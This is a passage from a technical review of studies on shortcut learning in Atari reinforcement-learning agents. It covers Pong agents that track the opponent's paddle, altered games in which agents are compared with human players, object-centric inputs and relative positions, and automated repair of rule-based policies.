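These PPO agents had 20 times as much training as those in the 2024 study and did no better against the frozen opponent. More training on ordinary Pong evidently doesn't remove the shortcut, as one would expect if both cues work equally well in the unmodified game.

IMPALA was the only agent whose score hardly changed, although it was one of the weaker agents at ordinary Pong. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its parallel data collection, its correction for outdated policies or its smoother updates may be responsible, but they did not test these separately. IMPALA also has a larger network than the DQN agents. The paper describes PPO's network in two conflicting ways, so comparing IMPALA with PPO doesn't show whether the network or the training algorithm matters more. IMPALA's result still shows that an agent can learn Pong from pixels without depending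 much on the opponent's movement.

### How a readable agent revealed the shortcut

Researchers first noticed the shortcut in agents that they had designed to be readable. These agents are called SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck agents. A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model that passes on only quantities a person can name, such as the position of a ball. A SCoBot has two of these stages and then chooses an action:

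$$s_t \xrightarrow{\;\omega\;} \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\;\mu\;} \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\;\rho\;} a_t$$

First, $\omega$ turns the recent frames $s_t$ into a list of objects $\Omega_t$, with properties such as position, size and colour. In the experiments, OCAtari supplied this list. Next, $\mu$ uses a fixed set of functions to compute relations $\Gamma_t$ from the objects, such as the speed of the ball or the vertical distance between two objects. Finally, $\rho$ uses these relations to choose the action $a_t$.

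The last stage is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether a distance is greater than 15 pixels. Trees are easy to read but hard to train by reinforcement learning. Delfosse and colleagues therefore first trained a small neural network with PPO, then used the VIPER algorithm to turn its policy into a tree. For any moment in a game, a person can follow the path through the tree and see which quantities led to the action.

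When the researchers did this for Pong, the path depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This puzzled them until they examined the opponent's movements and found that it follows the ball closely. They suggest that the agent prefers to use the distance between the paddles because the ball flickers. That explanation seems less convincing for SCoBots than for pixel agents, since OCAtari can read an object's position from memory even when the console hasn't drawn it.

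The tree describes only the SCoBot, and an agent that plays from pixels could have learned something else. To find out, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Pixel-based PPO agents, SCoBots and several DQN agents all dropped to about the level of random play. The agents' saliency maps had correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but a viewer would naturally assume that the agent was watching the paddle in order to aim past it, and so would not have expected the drop.

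For pixel agents, freezing the opponent is a cleaner test than hiding it, because hiding it removes an object that was on the screen throughout training. The Breakout experiments with added shapes showed that even an irrelevant change to the picture can ruin an agent's play. When the opponent is frozen, every object looks normal and only the relation between the opponent's paddle and the ball is new. The two tests together are more convincing than either alone.

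### Removing the opponent from the agent's inputs

A SCoBot's designer can delete an object from its list before training, which Delfosse and colleagues call pruning. They removed the opponent, so the agent had to decide where to move without it. On ordinary Pong, SCoBots with the full list averaged 17.2, the pruned ones 17.5, and pixel-based PPO agents with the same amount of training 16.4. The researchers also pruned some other inputs, such as colours, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the opponent. But it shows that an agent can play Pong well without seeing the opponent. The agent can win points by hitting the ball with the edge of its paddle, which produces steep shots that the opponent has trouble reaching.

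The pruned agents could also play when the opponent was invisible. This was almost guaranteed, because their input is the same whether or not the opponent is visible. But it confirms that this version of the game is playable, so the other agents' collapse was not inevitable.

Pruning works only if someone already knows which object is misleading and the agent's input consists of separate objects. It also discards information that could be useful, since a player who sees the opponent can aim away from it. The researchers also tried a less drastic change, an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, mainly to speed up learning. An untrained agent scored a point about every 820 steps with this reward, compared with about every 2,230 without it. Agents trained with the reward also didn't depend on the opponent.

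The obvious remedy for a pixel agent is to train it with the frozen opponent, which makes the shortcut unreliable from the start. This works for the frozen version itself, as the 18.1 in the first table shows. Those agents might not cope with an invisible opponent, though, because they could still have learned to use the opponent's paddle in some other way.

Masking the background may also help, even when the misleading object stays visible. Blüml and colleagues gave some PPO agents images showing only the objects, including the opponent. Against the frozen opponent, these agents still averaged 12, compared with −15 for PPO agents that saw the full screen.

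### Is this goal misgeneralisation?

The studies of Pong compare their result with a well-known one from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. As Delfosse and colleagues recount, Langosco and colleagues (2022) then moved the coin and found that the agents ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, has levels that vary in layout and scenery, but this did not prevent the failure because the coin was at the end of every level. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that procedural generation may not be enough. Variety helps against a shortcut only if it breaks the correlation that the shortcut depends on.

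The CoinRun result is a standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. Delfosse and colleagues classify the Pong result the same way, with following the opponent's paddle as the unintended goal. The comparison is reasonable in one respect, because both agents learned to rely on something that had always coincided with what their designers wanted.

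The Pong agents did not remain competent in the usual sense, because they missed the ball and lost. The CoinRun agent still gets past the obstacles, so it has kept its skill at moving through a level but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. A simpler explanation for the Pong agents is that they are still trying to return the ball but have a poor way of working out where it is. On this view, their goal has not changed, and the failure is one of perception, or more precisely of tracking.

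The scores can't rule out the other description, because an agent whose goal was to stay level with the opponent would also miss the steeper shots. A better test would shift the opponent's paddle by, say, 20 pixels while the ball is approaching and record how far the agent's paddle moves in response. In the simplified model above, the agent's paddle would move by $20(1-w)$ pixels, so the experiment would measure how much the agent relies on each cue. If the agent's paddle hardly moved, neither description would be right, and the agent would more likely be generally confused by an unfamiliar situation.

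If the agent's paddle moved by the full 20 pixels, that would confirm the shortcut but not identify the agent's goal. An agent whose goal is to match the opponent would make the same move as one that uses the opponent to locate the ball. CoinRun has some of the same ambiguity, since one could say that the agent uses the end of the level to locate the coin. But in CoinRun the agent passes a coin in plain view while carrying out a long, skilful sequence of moves towards another place. Matching the height of another paddle takes very little skill, so Pong offers no comparable evidence. "Shortcut" therefore describes the Pong result better than "goal misgeneralisation", at least until someone finds a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

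## Simplified games played by agents and by people

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 altered versions of 17 Atari games. Most of the alterations were meant as simplifications, such as freezing the opponent in Pong, which should make the game easier, or at least no harder. The researchers also asked people to play 15 of the altered versions. On average, people scored higher in 13 of these than in the original games. Even the agents that coped best, those trained with the IMPALA algorithm, lost more than half of their performance in 10 of the 15.

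### The argument

When an agent does worse in one of Atari's harder modes, the added difficulty may be the cause. Blüml and colleagues try to rule this out by comparing agents with people. They count a change as a simplification if people who have learned the original game do at least as well after it. If an agent then does much worse, they argue, added difficulty can't be the reason.

They also make the stronger claim that the agents rely on shortcuts and choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. A low score alone doesn't establish this, because an agent might also fail when the altered game requires a skill it had no reason to learn in training. They also assume that a game that is no harder for people is no harder for a learning algorithm, which is false for some of the games.

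### The altered games

Four of the changes illustrate the range:

- In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to the top of the screen to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. The altered version has no monkeys or coconuts, so nothing can hurt her on the way.
- In Freeway, all the cars stand still, and the chicken can walk across the road.
- In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting ice blocks. The altered version lines up the blocks and holds them still.
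- In Space Invaders, the three shields stand one or three pixels further to the right. People often don't notice.

Other versions change only colours, for example by making a boxer red in Boxing or the paddle and ball red in Breakout. Some versions are less obviously simpler, such as one that gives Ms. Pac-Man a different maze and one that replaces two of the banks in Bank Heist with police cars that chase the player.

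### How agents and people were tested

The pixel-based agents used the same six algorithms as in the Pong tests. Blüml and colleagues trained the PPO agents themselves and took the others from public collections, which had C51 agents for only 12 of the 17 games. The tests used sticky actions and a random number of idle steps at the start.

Each agent played 30 games of every version. The paper describes these both as ten games with each of three seeds and as 30 games by each of three trained agents, so it is unclear how many separately trained agents contributed to each score. This matters little where all six algorithms failed, but more where their results differ.

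For the human experiment, the researchers recruited adults of all ages through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person was assigned one game, practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. Participants received £7 plus a bonus of up to £3 based on their scores. The researchers did not look for expert players, because an expert might do well at any video game without adapting anything learned from the original.

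Of the 160 people who completed the study, the researchers kept 128, leaving out those who had stopped playing or reported technical problems. That is eight or nine people per game. (One passage gives 134 participants, and another gives 30 altered versions where the published scores cover 32. Blüml and colleagues had not posted a corrected version by January 2026.)

### Measuring the change

Scores in different games are not comparable, so the researchers calculated the relative change in each player's score after subtracting what random play would earn:

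$$\mathrm{PC}=\frac{(M_{\text{alt}}-R_{\text{alt}})-(M_{\text{orig}}-R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}}-R_{\text{orig}}|}$$

Here $M$ is the player's score and $R$ is the score of random play, each in the original or the altered game. A value of 0 means no change, and −100% means that the player's score has dropped to that of random play.

In Freeway, people averaged 17.7 crossings in ordinary traffic and 35.8 with the cars stopped. Random play earned 0 and about 0.5. The change for people is therefore

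$$\frac{(35.8-0.5)-(17.7-0)}{17.7-0}\approx 0.99$$

or +99%. DQN went from 27 crossings to none, which gives −102%, slightly below random play.

The measure becomes misleading when an agent's score in the original game is close to that of random play, because the formula then divides by a very small number. PPO scored 67 in ordinary Bowling and 80 in a version with only two pins. But the published scores for random play are 63 in the ordinary game and 90 in the altered one, so the formula gives a change of −369%. The random score of 63 is also doubtful, since the usual reference for random play in Bowling is 23.

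Subtracting the random score also doesn't correct for a change in how many points objects are worth. In Asterix, where the player catches objects, the altered version replaces the character with Obelix, and the score of random play rises from 219 to 2,063. The objects are probably worth more points, so a player with the same skill would appear to improve greatly.

### Results by game

Applying the formula to the published average scores gives these changes:

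| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar, different player figure | +218% | −92% | −74% | −83% |
| Asterix, Obelix as the player | +1,509% | −82% | −58% | +7,064% |
| Bank Heist, two extra police cars | −5% | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| Bowling, two pins | +118% | −70% | −369% | −57% |
| Boxing, red player | +53% | −103% | −102% | −104% |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | +32% | −98% | −99% | −75% |
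| Freeway, cars stopped | +99% | −102% | −77% | +4% |
| Frostbite, still ice | +479% | −96% | −99% | −104% |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | +429% | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | −37% | −90% | −98% | −87% |
| Pong, frozen opponent | +55% | −86% | −85% | −10% |
| River Raid, restricted firing | +1,355% | −98% | −97% | −93% |
| Seaquest, no enemies | +377% | −95% | −100% | −100% |
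| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | +61% | −91% | −19% | −29% |
| Star Gunner, no mountains | +30% | −14% | −47% | +3% |

By the same calculation, DQN lost more than half of its performance in 14 of the 15 games, PPO and i-DQN in 13, M-DQN in 12 and IMPALA in 10. C51 did so in eight of the ten games that had C51 agents. Leaving out Bowling, whose baseline is doubtful, would lower most of these counts by one.

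IMPALA could still average above the human reference on the altered games because its scores on some of the original games were far above that reference. When the paddle and ball in Breakout were red, its performance fell 75%, but it still scored 76, about 2.6 times the human reference after subtracting the random-play score from both.

The drop in scores after colour changes is hard to explain by added difficulty. All six agents saw the screen in greyscale, so a new colour changed only the brightness they saw. In Boxing, where the maximum is 100 points, the agents averaged between 77 and 99 with the usual white boxer and between −7 and −1 with a red one. In River Raid, where the player flies a jet along a river, new colours reduced their scores from over 11,000 to between 234 and 721. Random play earned 1,476 on the same recoloured screen, more than any of the agents.

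The effect of a colour change is hard to predict. Painting all the bricks in Breakout red made little difference to the scores of PPO, which went from 391 to 413, or DQN, which went from 123 to 144. But Beylier and colleagues found that their DQN agents lost nearly all of their performance when the bricks changed colour. The two studies used different agents and possibly different shades, so neither result can be taken as typical of DQN.

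### Where the cars stop

Blüml and colleagues tested two versions of Freeway in which all the cars stand still but in different places. The results show how particular the failures are:

| Crossings | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | M-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 27 | 32 | 31 | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| Cars stopped | 0 | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Cars stopped, "edge" version | 6 | 34 | 39 | 11 | 0 | 40 |

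PPO, C51 and M-DQN did better in the "edge" version than in ordinary traffic but rarely or never crossed in the other version. IMPALA did the reverse. So for most of these agents, whether stationary cars cause a failure depends on where the cars are.

An agent may have learned to wait when a car is close to the chicken's path. This works in ordinary traffic because the car soon passes, but if the car has stopped, the agent would wait for the rest of the game. The researchers did not test this explanation, but they could by moving one stopped car at a time towards the chicken and noting when the agent stops crossing.

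Moving the shields in Space Invaders also affected the agents unevenly. When the shields shifted by one pixel, DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314 and M-DQN's from 6,183 to 2,863, while PPO and i-DQN scored slightly higher than before. When they shifted by three pixels, every agent did worse. Scores vary so much from game to game that small differences mean little, but DQN's drop is much larger than that variation. The shields still block shots the same way, so a player has almost nothing new to learn.

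Simplification sometimes helps agents too. One version of the shooting game Star Gunner keeps the flying enemies still. In this version, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106, presumably because the targets were easier to hit. PPO's score fell from 29,288 to 4,244, even though its targets were also still.

### How good the human comparison is

People did worse on two games after they were altered, so those changes are not simplifications by the researchers' definition. In Bank Heist the drop was slight. Robberies earn more in the altered version, but the extra police cars never stop chasing the player, so the outcome depends on how well the player escapes. In Ms. Pac-Man people's average score fell from 997 to 674. Blüml and colleagues suggest the players were tired, since most had already begun to do worse before the maze changed. They also suggest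 people may have overfitted by settling on a safe route that the new maze doesn't have. The agents' scores fell far more than people's, by between 67% and 98%.

The evidence that people did better is stronger in six of the other 13 games (Asterix, Bowling, Freeway, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest), where the 95% confidence intervals for the two versions are clearly separate. The intervals overlap in the other seven. Overlap doesn't rule out an improvement, and the argument depends only on the altered games being no harder. But with eight or nine people per game, the experiment could also have missed a moderate decline.

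In Boxing and Breakout, as in Pong, people played too poorly for their scores to show much. They averaged −2.8 in Boxing, which is worse than random play, and 8 points in Breakout, where the usual human reference is about 30. For the colour changes, the altered screen is more convincing evidence than these scores, because everything on it is still visible.

Some of the improvement may also come from practice, since everyone played the altered version last. A control group that played the original game throughout would have shown how much practice contributed. Practice can hardly explain the fivefold increase in Kangaroo, but it could easily explain the 30% increase in Star Gunner.

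People also had two advantages over the agents. They could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' policies stayed fixed, and they were given instructions. The sample page for Freeway explains the aim of the game and states that all the cars are stopped. A person who reads this knows to walk straight across, whereas an agent has to work out from the screen that the cars will not move.

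These differences make it harder to treat the gap as a comparison of how well people and agents apply what they have already learned, but they don't undermine the finding that the agents' skills are narrow. The title, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, is also broader than the paper's claim. In a footnote, the researchers define intelligence for their purposes as the ability to adapt to simplifications of this kind.

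### Agents trained on the altered games

The 2025 study did not train any agents on the altered games, so it did not directly test whether the algorithms could learn them. The 2024 HackAtari paper by Delfosse and colleagues includes this test for PPO. It also reports scores from a small group of people, at least three per game, who practised until they felt comfortable and then played each version for five minutes.

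| Game and change | PPO, original game | PPO, altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Freeway, cars in line | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway, cars all black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Frostbite, still ice | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
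| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |

In most rows, PPO learns the altered game about as well as the original, or better. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents trained on the new maze scored 2,228, while ordinary agents dropped to 456, so nearly all of that drop comes from the ordinary agents' training. Training agents on the altered game is a more informative test than the human one, which gives conflicting results for Ms. Pac-Man, as people did better in a new maze in 2024 and worse in 2025.

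Boxing and Kangaroo show why human scores can't replace the control of training an agent on the modified game. People did worse at Boxing with one arm disabled, so their scores would not class that version as a simplification. But PPO learned to score 82.2 with one arm, so the ordinary agents' drop to 1.9 was avoidable. In Kangaroo without dangers, people scored five times as much, but PPO scored nothing even when it trained on that version. The same happened in Donkey Kong, a platform game in which the player climbs past rolling barrels.

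Delfosse and colleagues write that agents trained on the altered games consistently master the changes, but in two games these agents score zero. In those games, narrow training alone can't explain a zero for an agent trained on the original, since an agent trained on the altered version does no better.

Nothing can kill the player in the simplified version of Donkey Kong, so the researchers ended the game at 50,000 points, and every human player reached that limit. Their score shows that people could finish the level repeatedly, but not how much easier it had become.

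### How removing enemies removes rewards

In ordinary Kangaroo, the player scores by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. Monkeys come to the player, so an agent that moves and punches at random will sometimes hit one, receive points and learn to do it again. Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys earns about 4.5 times as many points as rescuing the joey, which the manual describes as the goal, so an agent trained on the score has little incentive to climb to the joey.

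Without the monkeys, the player can no longer earn those points. The fruit and the joey remain, but reaching them takes a long series of suitable moves, and random play averaged zero in both studies. The game is easy for a person, because the person has instructions on where to go and nothing is in the way. A learning algorithm has no such instructions and has to find a reward before it can learn how to get one.

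The rule by which PPO and similar algorithms learn makes this more precise. In its basic form, it changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,A_t\Big]$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage of action $a_t$, measured against the critic's prediction. If every game ends with no points, the critic soon learns to predict zero. Every advantage is then zero too, and the algorithm has no information about which actions to make more likely.

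If an agent that plays randomly reaches a reward in a fraction $p$ of its games, it needs $1/p$ games on average to find the first one. Removing the monkeys makes the rescue safer but also makes $p$ very small, so the game becomes easier for a person and harder for an algorithm.

An experiment in the 2024 paper supports this explanation. A version called "Safe and Close" removes the dangers and starts the kangaroo on a random floor, sometimes near the joey. Agents trained on this version do learn to reach the joey. PPO can evidently learn the rescue if the kangaroo starts close enough to find the reward by chance.

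Seaquest has the same problem. Without enemies to shoot, the player can score only by collecting six divers and bringing them to the surface. In a further set of altered games, PPO could learn every version except this one, and Delfosse and colleagues attribute the failure to scarce rewards, as in Kangaroo.

Stopping the cars in Freeway has the opposite effect. The chicken earns a point only when it reaches the far side, which random play almost never achieves in traffic. With the cars stopped, an agent finds its first rewards in less than a million steps. Delfosse and colleagues used this to train a C51 agent that had failed to learn the ordinary game when it had to choose an action on every frame. It learned to cross after 7 million steps with the cars stopped and 3 million in traffic.

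### Which failures the objection explains

The objection matters most for games in which the change removes or replaces a main source of points, such as Kangaroo, Seaquest, and River Raid with restricted firing. In that version of River Raid, the player can shoot only at unavoidable obstacles and earns points by dodging enemies. An agent that has learned to shoot for points can no longer score that way, however well it understands the original game. Its low score shows that it doesn't switch to another source of points, but isn't evidence of a shortcut.

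Even in these games, the objection may not explain all the results. The C51 agent averaged over 120,000 points in ordinary Seaquest, which it could hardly have done without surfacing for oxygen. It had probably learned most of what a rescue requires, yet it scored zero when the enemies were removed. M-DQN and i-DQN still averaged over 1,000 points without enemies, so agents trained on the original game can earn rewards in the altered one.

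The objection about missing rewards doesn't apply to Freeway, where cars never earn the player points and each crossing still earns one. When the cars were stopped, C51 agents trained in ordinary traffic fell from 32 crossings to none, even though people crossed twice as often as before and C51 can learn to cross among stopped cars. Neither added difficulty nor missing rewards explains this drop. The new colours in Boxing and the moved shields in Space Invaders also don't change the rewards, although neither study trained agents on those exact versions.

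Frostbite is harder to judge. In the 2024 study, PPO's score hardly fell on still ice, from 313 to 265, although agents trained on still ice reached 991. In 2025, PPO's score fell from 301 to 9 on what sounds like the same change. Random play's score also fell in the later version, from 71 to 8, but not in the earlier one. The newer layout may therefore make the first rewards harder to reach, and only an agent trained on it could show whether this matters.

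### The researchers' reply and stated limits

Blüml and colleagues' discussion of Kangaroo implies a reply to the objection about removed rewards, though they do not answer it directly. They regard rescuing the joey as the real goal, so an agent that prefers to fight monkeys is misaligned, whatever earns points. On this view, the agent's zero on the altered game is evidence of the problem they set out to find. They add that agents need more than reward to understand a task, and recommend building in more of the assumptions that people bring to it. Giving agents objects instead of pixels is one attempt at this, but most of these agents also did badly when the gameplay changed.

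This is a fair description of the gap between what the designers wanted and what the agents do. It is less convincing as a criticism of how the agents learn, because here they learned what the score rewarded. A different reward might be enough to correct their behaviour. The 2024 paper gives two examples, a reward for progress towards the joey and one for collecting divers in Seaquest, which a language model had written. PPO agents learned from both.

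The researchers acknowledge that Atari games look simple and that the results may not carry over to more realistic settings. They also expect that developers could tune agents to these variations as the collection becomes better known, but they believe an agent that could handle enough of them after training only on the original game would probably have learned the intended task. The variations also have no common scale of difficulty. DQN lost about 90% of its performance both when the shields moved three pixels and when Ms. Pac-Man entered a new maze, but the first loss is much harder to excuse.

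## Agents that are given objects instead of pixels

The six algorithms in the comparison with human players all learned from pixels, so they might have failed because they had to find the objects in the picture. In the same study, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues tested this by running agents that receive the objects directly on the 15 altered games. New colours hardly affected these agents, but they still lost much of their score under most changes to the gameplay.

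### Masks, planes and lists

Researchers can give an agent objects as a simplified picture or as a list of numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) compares several versions of both. The picture-based approach, called Object-Centric Attention via Masking (OCCAM), needs only a box around each object, and the agent can keep the kind of network it would use for ordinary screens.

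- Object masks black out the background and leave the objects as they look.
- Binary masks also replace every object with a plain white box.
- Class masks give the boxes a different shade for each type of object.
- Planes put each type of object in a separate black-and-white image.
- An object list contains no picture, only properties such as position and size.

Giving agents objects as extra image planes is an older approach. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes agents that receive the colour screen and one extra image per detected object. In *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Lake (2020) gave a Rainbow agent similar input in Frostbite, using masks they made by hand from pixel colours and locations.

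The test on the 15 altered games included agents given binary masks, agents given planes, an ordinary neural network that takes an object list as input, and SCoBots, which compute relations between the listed objects and choose actions with a decision tree. All of these agents learned with PPO, so pixel-based PPO is the natural baseline.

### Results on the altered games

Three of the 15 changes affect only how something looks: the new player figure in Amidar, the red boxer in Boxing, and the red paddle and ball in Breakout. These changes barely affected the object-based agents, whereas pixel-based PPO lost between 74% and 102% of its performance.

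Most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance. SCoBots did best, losing less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. If those nine include the three games with visual changes, SCoBots lost less than 30% in six of the 12 games with altered gameplay. By the published averages, pixel-based PPO lost less than 30% in only one of the 15 games, and IMPALA, which also plays from pixels, did so in five.

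Over the full set of 32 variations, the human-normalised score fell by about 120 percentage points for pixel-based PPO, 70 for binary masks, 60 each for planes and the network with an object list, and 20 for SCoBots. This measure somewhat favours weak agents, since an agent with a low score on the original games has fewer points to lose. IMPALA, another pixel-based agent, lost about 50 points, roughly the same as most of the object-based agents.

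The gap between SCoBots and the plain network suggests that the object list alone does not explain SCoBots' robustness. SCoBots also use ready-made relations, such as the distance between two objects, and a decision tree instead of a network. The tree may help because it sends an extreme value down the same branch as the nearest familiar values, while a network's output can keep changing as the value becomes more extreme. The comparison does not show how much each difference contributes.

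Some of the failures do not depend on whether an agent is given objects or pixels. In Kangaroo, for example, removing the monkeys also removes an agent's main source of points.

### Why colours stop mattering and opponents don't

Let $g$ be the function that draws the game state $s$ on the screen, $g'$ the same function with new colours, and $\omega$ the extractor that turns a screen into objects. If the extractor finds the same objects in both pictures, every policy $\pi$ that uses only its output must act the same way:

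$$\omega(g'(s))=\omega(g(s)) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(\omega(g'(s)))=\pi(\omega(g(s)))$$

Recolouring the game does not affect the agent because it never receives the colour, not because it has learned to ignore it. This also depends on how the extractor finds objects. OCAtari can read their positions from the console's memory, which recolouring does not change. An extractor that recognised objects by their colour would fail on a recoloured game, and so would the agent.

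Shortcuts between objects are different. An object list still shows the opponent's paddle following the ball in Pong. It may even make the shortcut easier to learn, since the paddle's height is now a single clean number. In the OCCAM paper, Blüml and colleagues trained PPO agents on ordinary Pong with each kind of input and then froze the opponent or made it invisible:

| Input | Ordinary Pong | Frozen opponent | Invisible opponent |
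|---|---|---|---|
| Grey pixels | 21 | −4 | not reported |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| Object list | 21 | −21 | −21 |

The agent with the object list went from winning every point to losing every point. Agents given masks did much better, although the masks also show the opponent's paddle. Earlier work on SCoBots had claimed that an agent needs a symbolic description of the game to avoid this shortcut, but the researchers argue that it does not. In their view, masks draw attention to the objects, and the network's image filters favour things that are close together. The ball touches the agent's paddle and the opponent's paddle never does, so the ball becomes the easier cue.

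This explanation is plausible for the difference between masks and lists, because a list doesn't show which objects are close together. It is less convincing for the difference between masks and ordinary pixels. The pixel agent has the same kind of filters, and Pong's background is so plain that hiding it removes very little. The results with the frozen opponent also varied widely, with intervals from −2 to 20 for binary masks and from −1 to 20 for planes.

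The same six researchers returned to planes in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026). They tested trained agents on Atari games with controlled changes, without training them further. Planes made the agents substantially more robust, and their scores on the ordinary games stayed competitive. Agents that received both planes and raw pixels were more robust than agents with pixels alone and needed less experience to learn. In the JAXtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues object that work of this kind can improve robustness without isolating which assumptions about the game an agent has learned.

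### What a mask can hide

One reason to keep the pixels as well is that object masks can leave out things the agent needs to see. In River Raid, OCCAM's masks remove the river, so the agent cannot see the banks it has to avoid. This made no difference in the ordinary game, where every version of the agent scored around 8,000 points, and Blüml and colleagues take that as a sign that the remaining information is sufficient. But in the "Linear River" variation, the agents with masks or planes fell to between 2,700 and 2,950 points, while the pixel agent still scored 6,689.

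An agent that can't see the river's banks has to infer where they are, perhaps from the objects on the river or from a memorised course. Either method could work until the river changes shape. Here the mask probably created a shortcut by hiding the banks, since an agent that could see them wouldn't need one.

Hiding the background can still help an agent learn. In ordinary Ms. Pac-Man, the planes agent scored 7,188 without seeing the maze walls, while the pixel agent scored 3,174. But a high score on the original maze doesn't show whether the agent can find its way through a new one.

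### Positions relative to the player

An object list normally gives each position relative to a fixed corner of the screen. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, measure positions from an anchor instead, usually the player's own figure. If $p^i$ is the position of object $i$ and $p^\psi$ that of the anchor, the agent receives $p^i-p^\psi$. Shifting the whole scene by any amount $b$ then changes nothing:

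$$(p^i+b)-(p^\psi+b)=p^i-p^\psi$$

Objects' positions and velocities are both given relative to the player. In Asterix, for example, a cauldron five pixels to the player's right gives the same input on every platform, so the agent has to learn how to respond to it only once.

Derstroff and colleagues trained PPO agents on 13 games, with five seeds each, and tested them on altered versions of ten. They gave both kinds of list to a plain network and to a transformer, a network that handles the objects as a set and can relate them to one another. Each cell below shows the score before and after the change:

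| Game and change | Pixels | Fixed positions, plain network | Fixed positions, transformer | Relative positions, plain network | Relative positions, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, invisible opponent | 17 → 17 | 18 → −19 | 18 → −20 | 18 → 18 | 13 → 14 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 32 → 32 | 31 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 32 → 32 | 32 → 32 |
| Frostbite, ice rearranged | 285 → 46 | 516 → 32 | 258 → 118 | 288 → 168 | 261 → 215 |
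| Ms. Pac-Man, level 2 | 3,907 → 466 | 2,399 → 128 | 217 → 413 | 3,643 → 241 | 2,449 → 214 |
| Overall loss, ten games | 7% | 62% | 30% | 7% | 4% |

Relative positions make object lists more robust, but they give agents little advantage over pixels on these variations, because the pixel agent lost only 7% overall. The same algorithm lost more than half its performance in 13 of the 15 games in the comparison with people, so these ten variations were probably milder for it.

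The overall figures also obscure some severe failures, because they are interquartile means and can largely exclude a collapse in two games out of ten. In Ms. Pac-Man, every agent that had learned the original game lost about 90% or more of its score. The exception in the table, the transformer with fixed positions, had barely learned the original game.

The Pong result for pixel agents conflicts with the earlier SCoBots study, in which pixel-based PPO agents dropped to about random play when the opponent became invisible. Both studies used PPO, so the difference presumably comes from training details or from how the researchers hid the opponent. The shortcut therefore may not be a fixed property of pixel agents.

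Giving an agent relative positions does not rule out the shortcut either. The SCoBot that ignored the ball relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles, which is itself a position relative to the player. Derstroff and colleagues did not test with a frozen opponent, which is the cleaner test of the shortcut.

Relative positions have a clear advantage when the whole picture moves. When the researchers shifted the game within its empty border, the pixel agent lost 88% of its performance and the agents with fixed positions lost 44% to 50%. The agents with relative positions lost 5% or less. The equation guarantees that they lose nothing apart from chance variation between games.

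### Repairing a policy by editing its rules

If an agent's policy consists of readable rules about objects, someone can also correct it after a failure without retraining. *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. Its agent acts from a knowledge base, a structured file of facts, conditions and rules that a fixed program executes. Between test runs, a language model reads the record of a failure and proposes an edit to the knowledge base. The language model does not help choose actions once the agent is in use.

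A separate program checks that the edit is well formed, and a verifier then runs the edited knowledge base $K'$ against the old one, $K$. It accepts the edit only if

$$M_{\text{protect}}(K')\ge M_{\text{protect}}(K)\quad\text{and}\quad M_{\text{focus}}(K')>M_{\text{focus}}(K)$$

where $M_{\text{focus}}$ is the success rate on the kind of task that failed and $M_{\text{protect}}$ the rate on tasks that must not get worse. The verifier also accepts an unchanged success rate on the failed tasks if another measure chosen in advance improves, such as the number of invalid actions.

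Cao and colleagues' main example for Kintsugi is ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form; they did not test it on Atari. In one failure, the agent stood in front of a closed cabinet and kept trying to put an object inside. The repair was a rule to open a closed container first. Starting with no task rules, the system solved 41 of 134 tasks after eight rules were added, 59 after two more, and all 134 after another three.

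The perfect score does not measure how well the rules cope with new kinds of task, and Cao and colleagues caution against reading it as open-ended generalisation. Elsewhere, the system succeeded in 52% of online shopping tasks and in 2,458 of 2,500 trials with a simulated robot arm. On a different set of robot tasks, it succeeded in 68 of 75 trials but failed all five attempts to hang up a tool.

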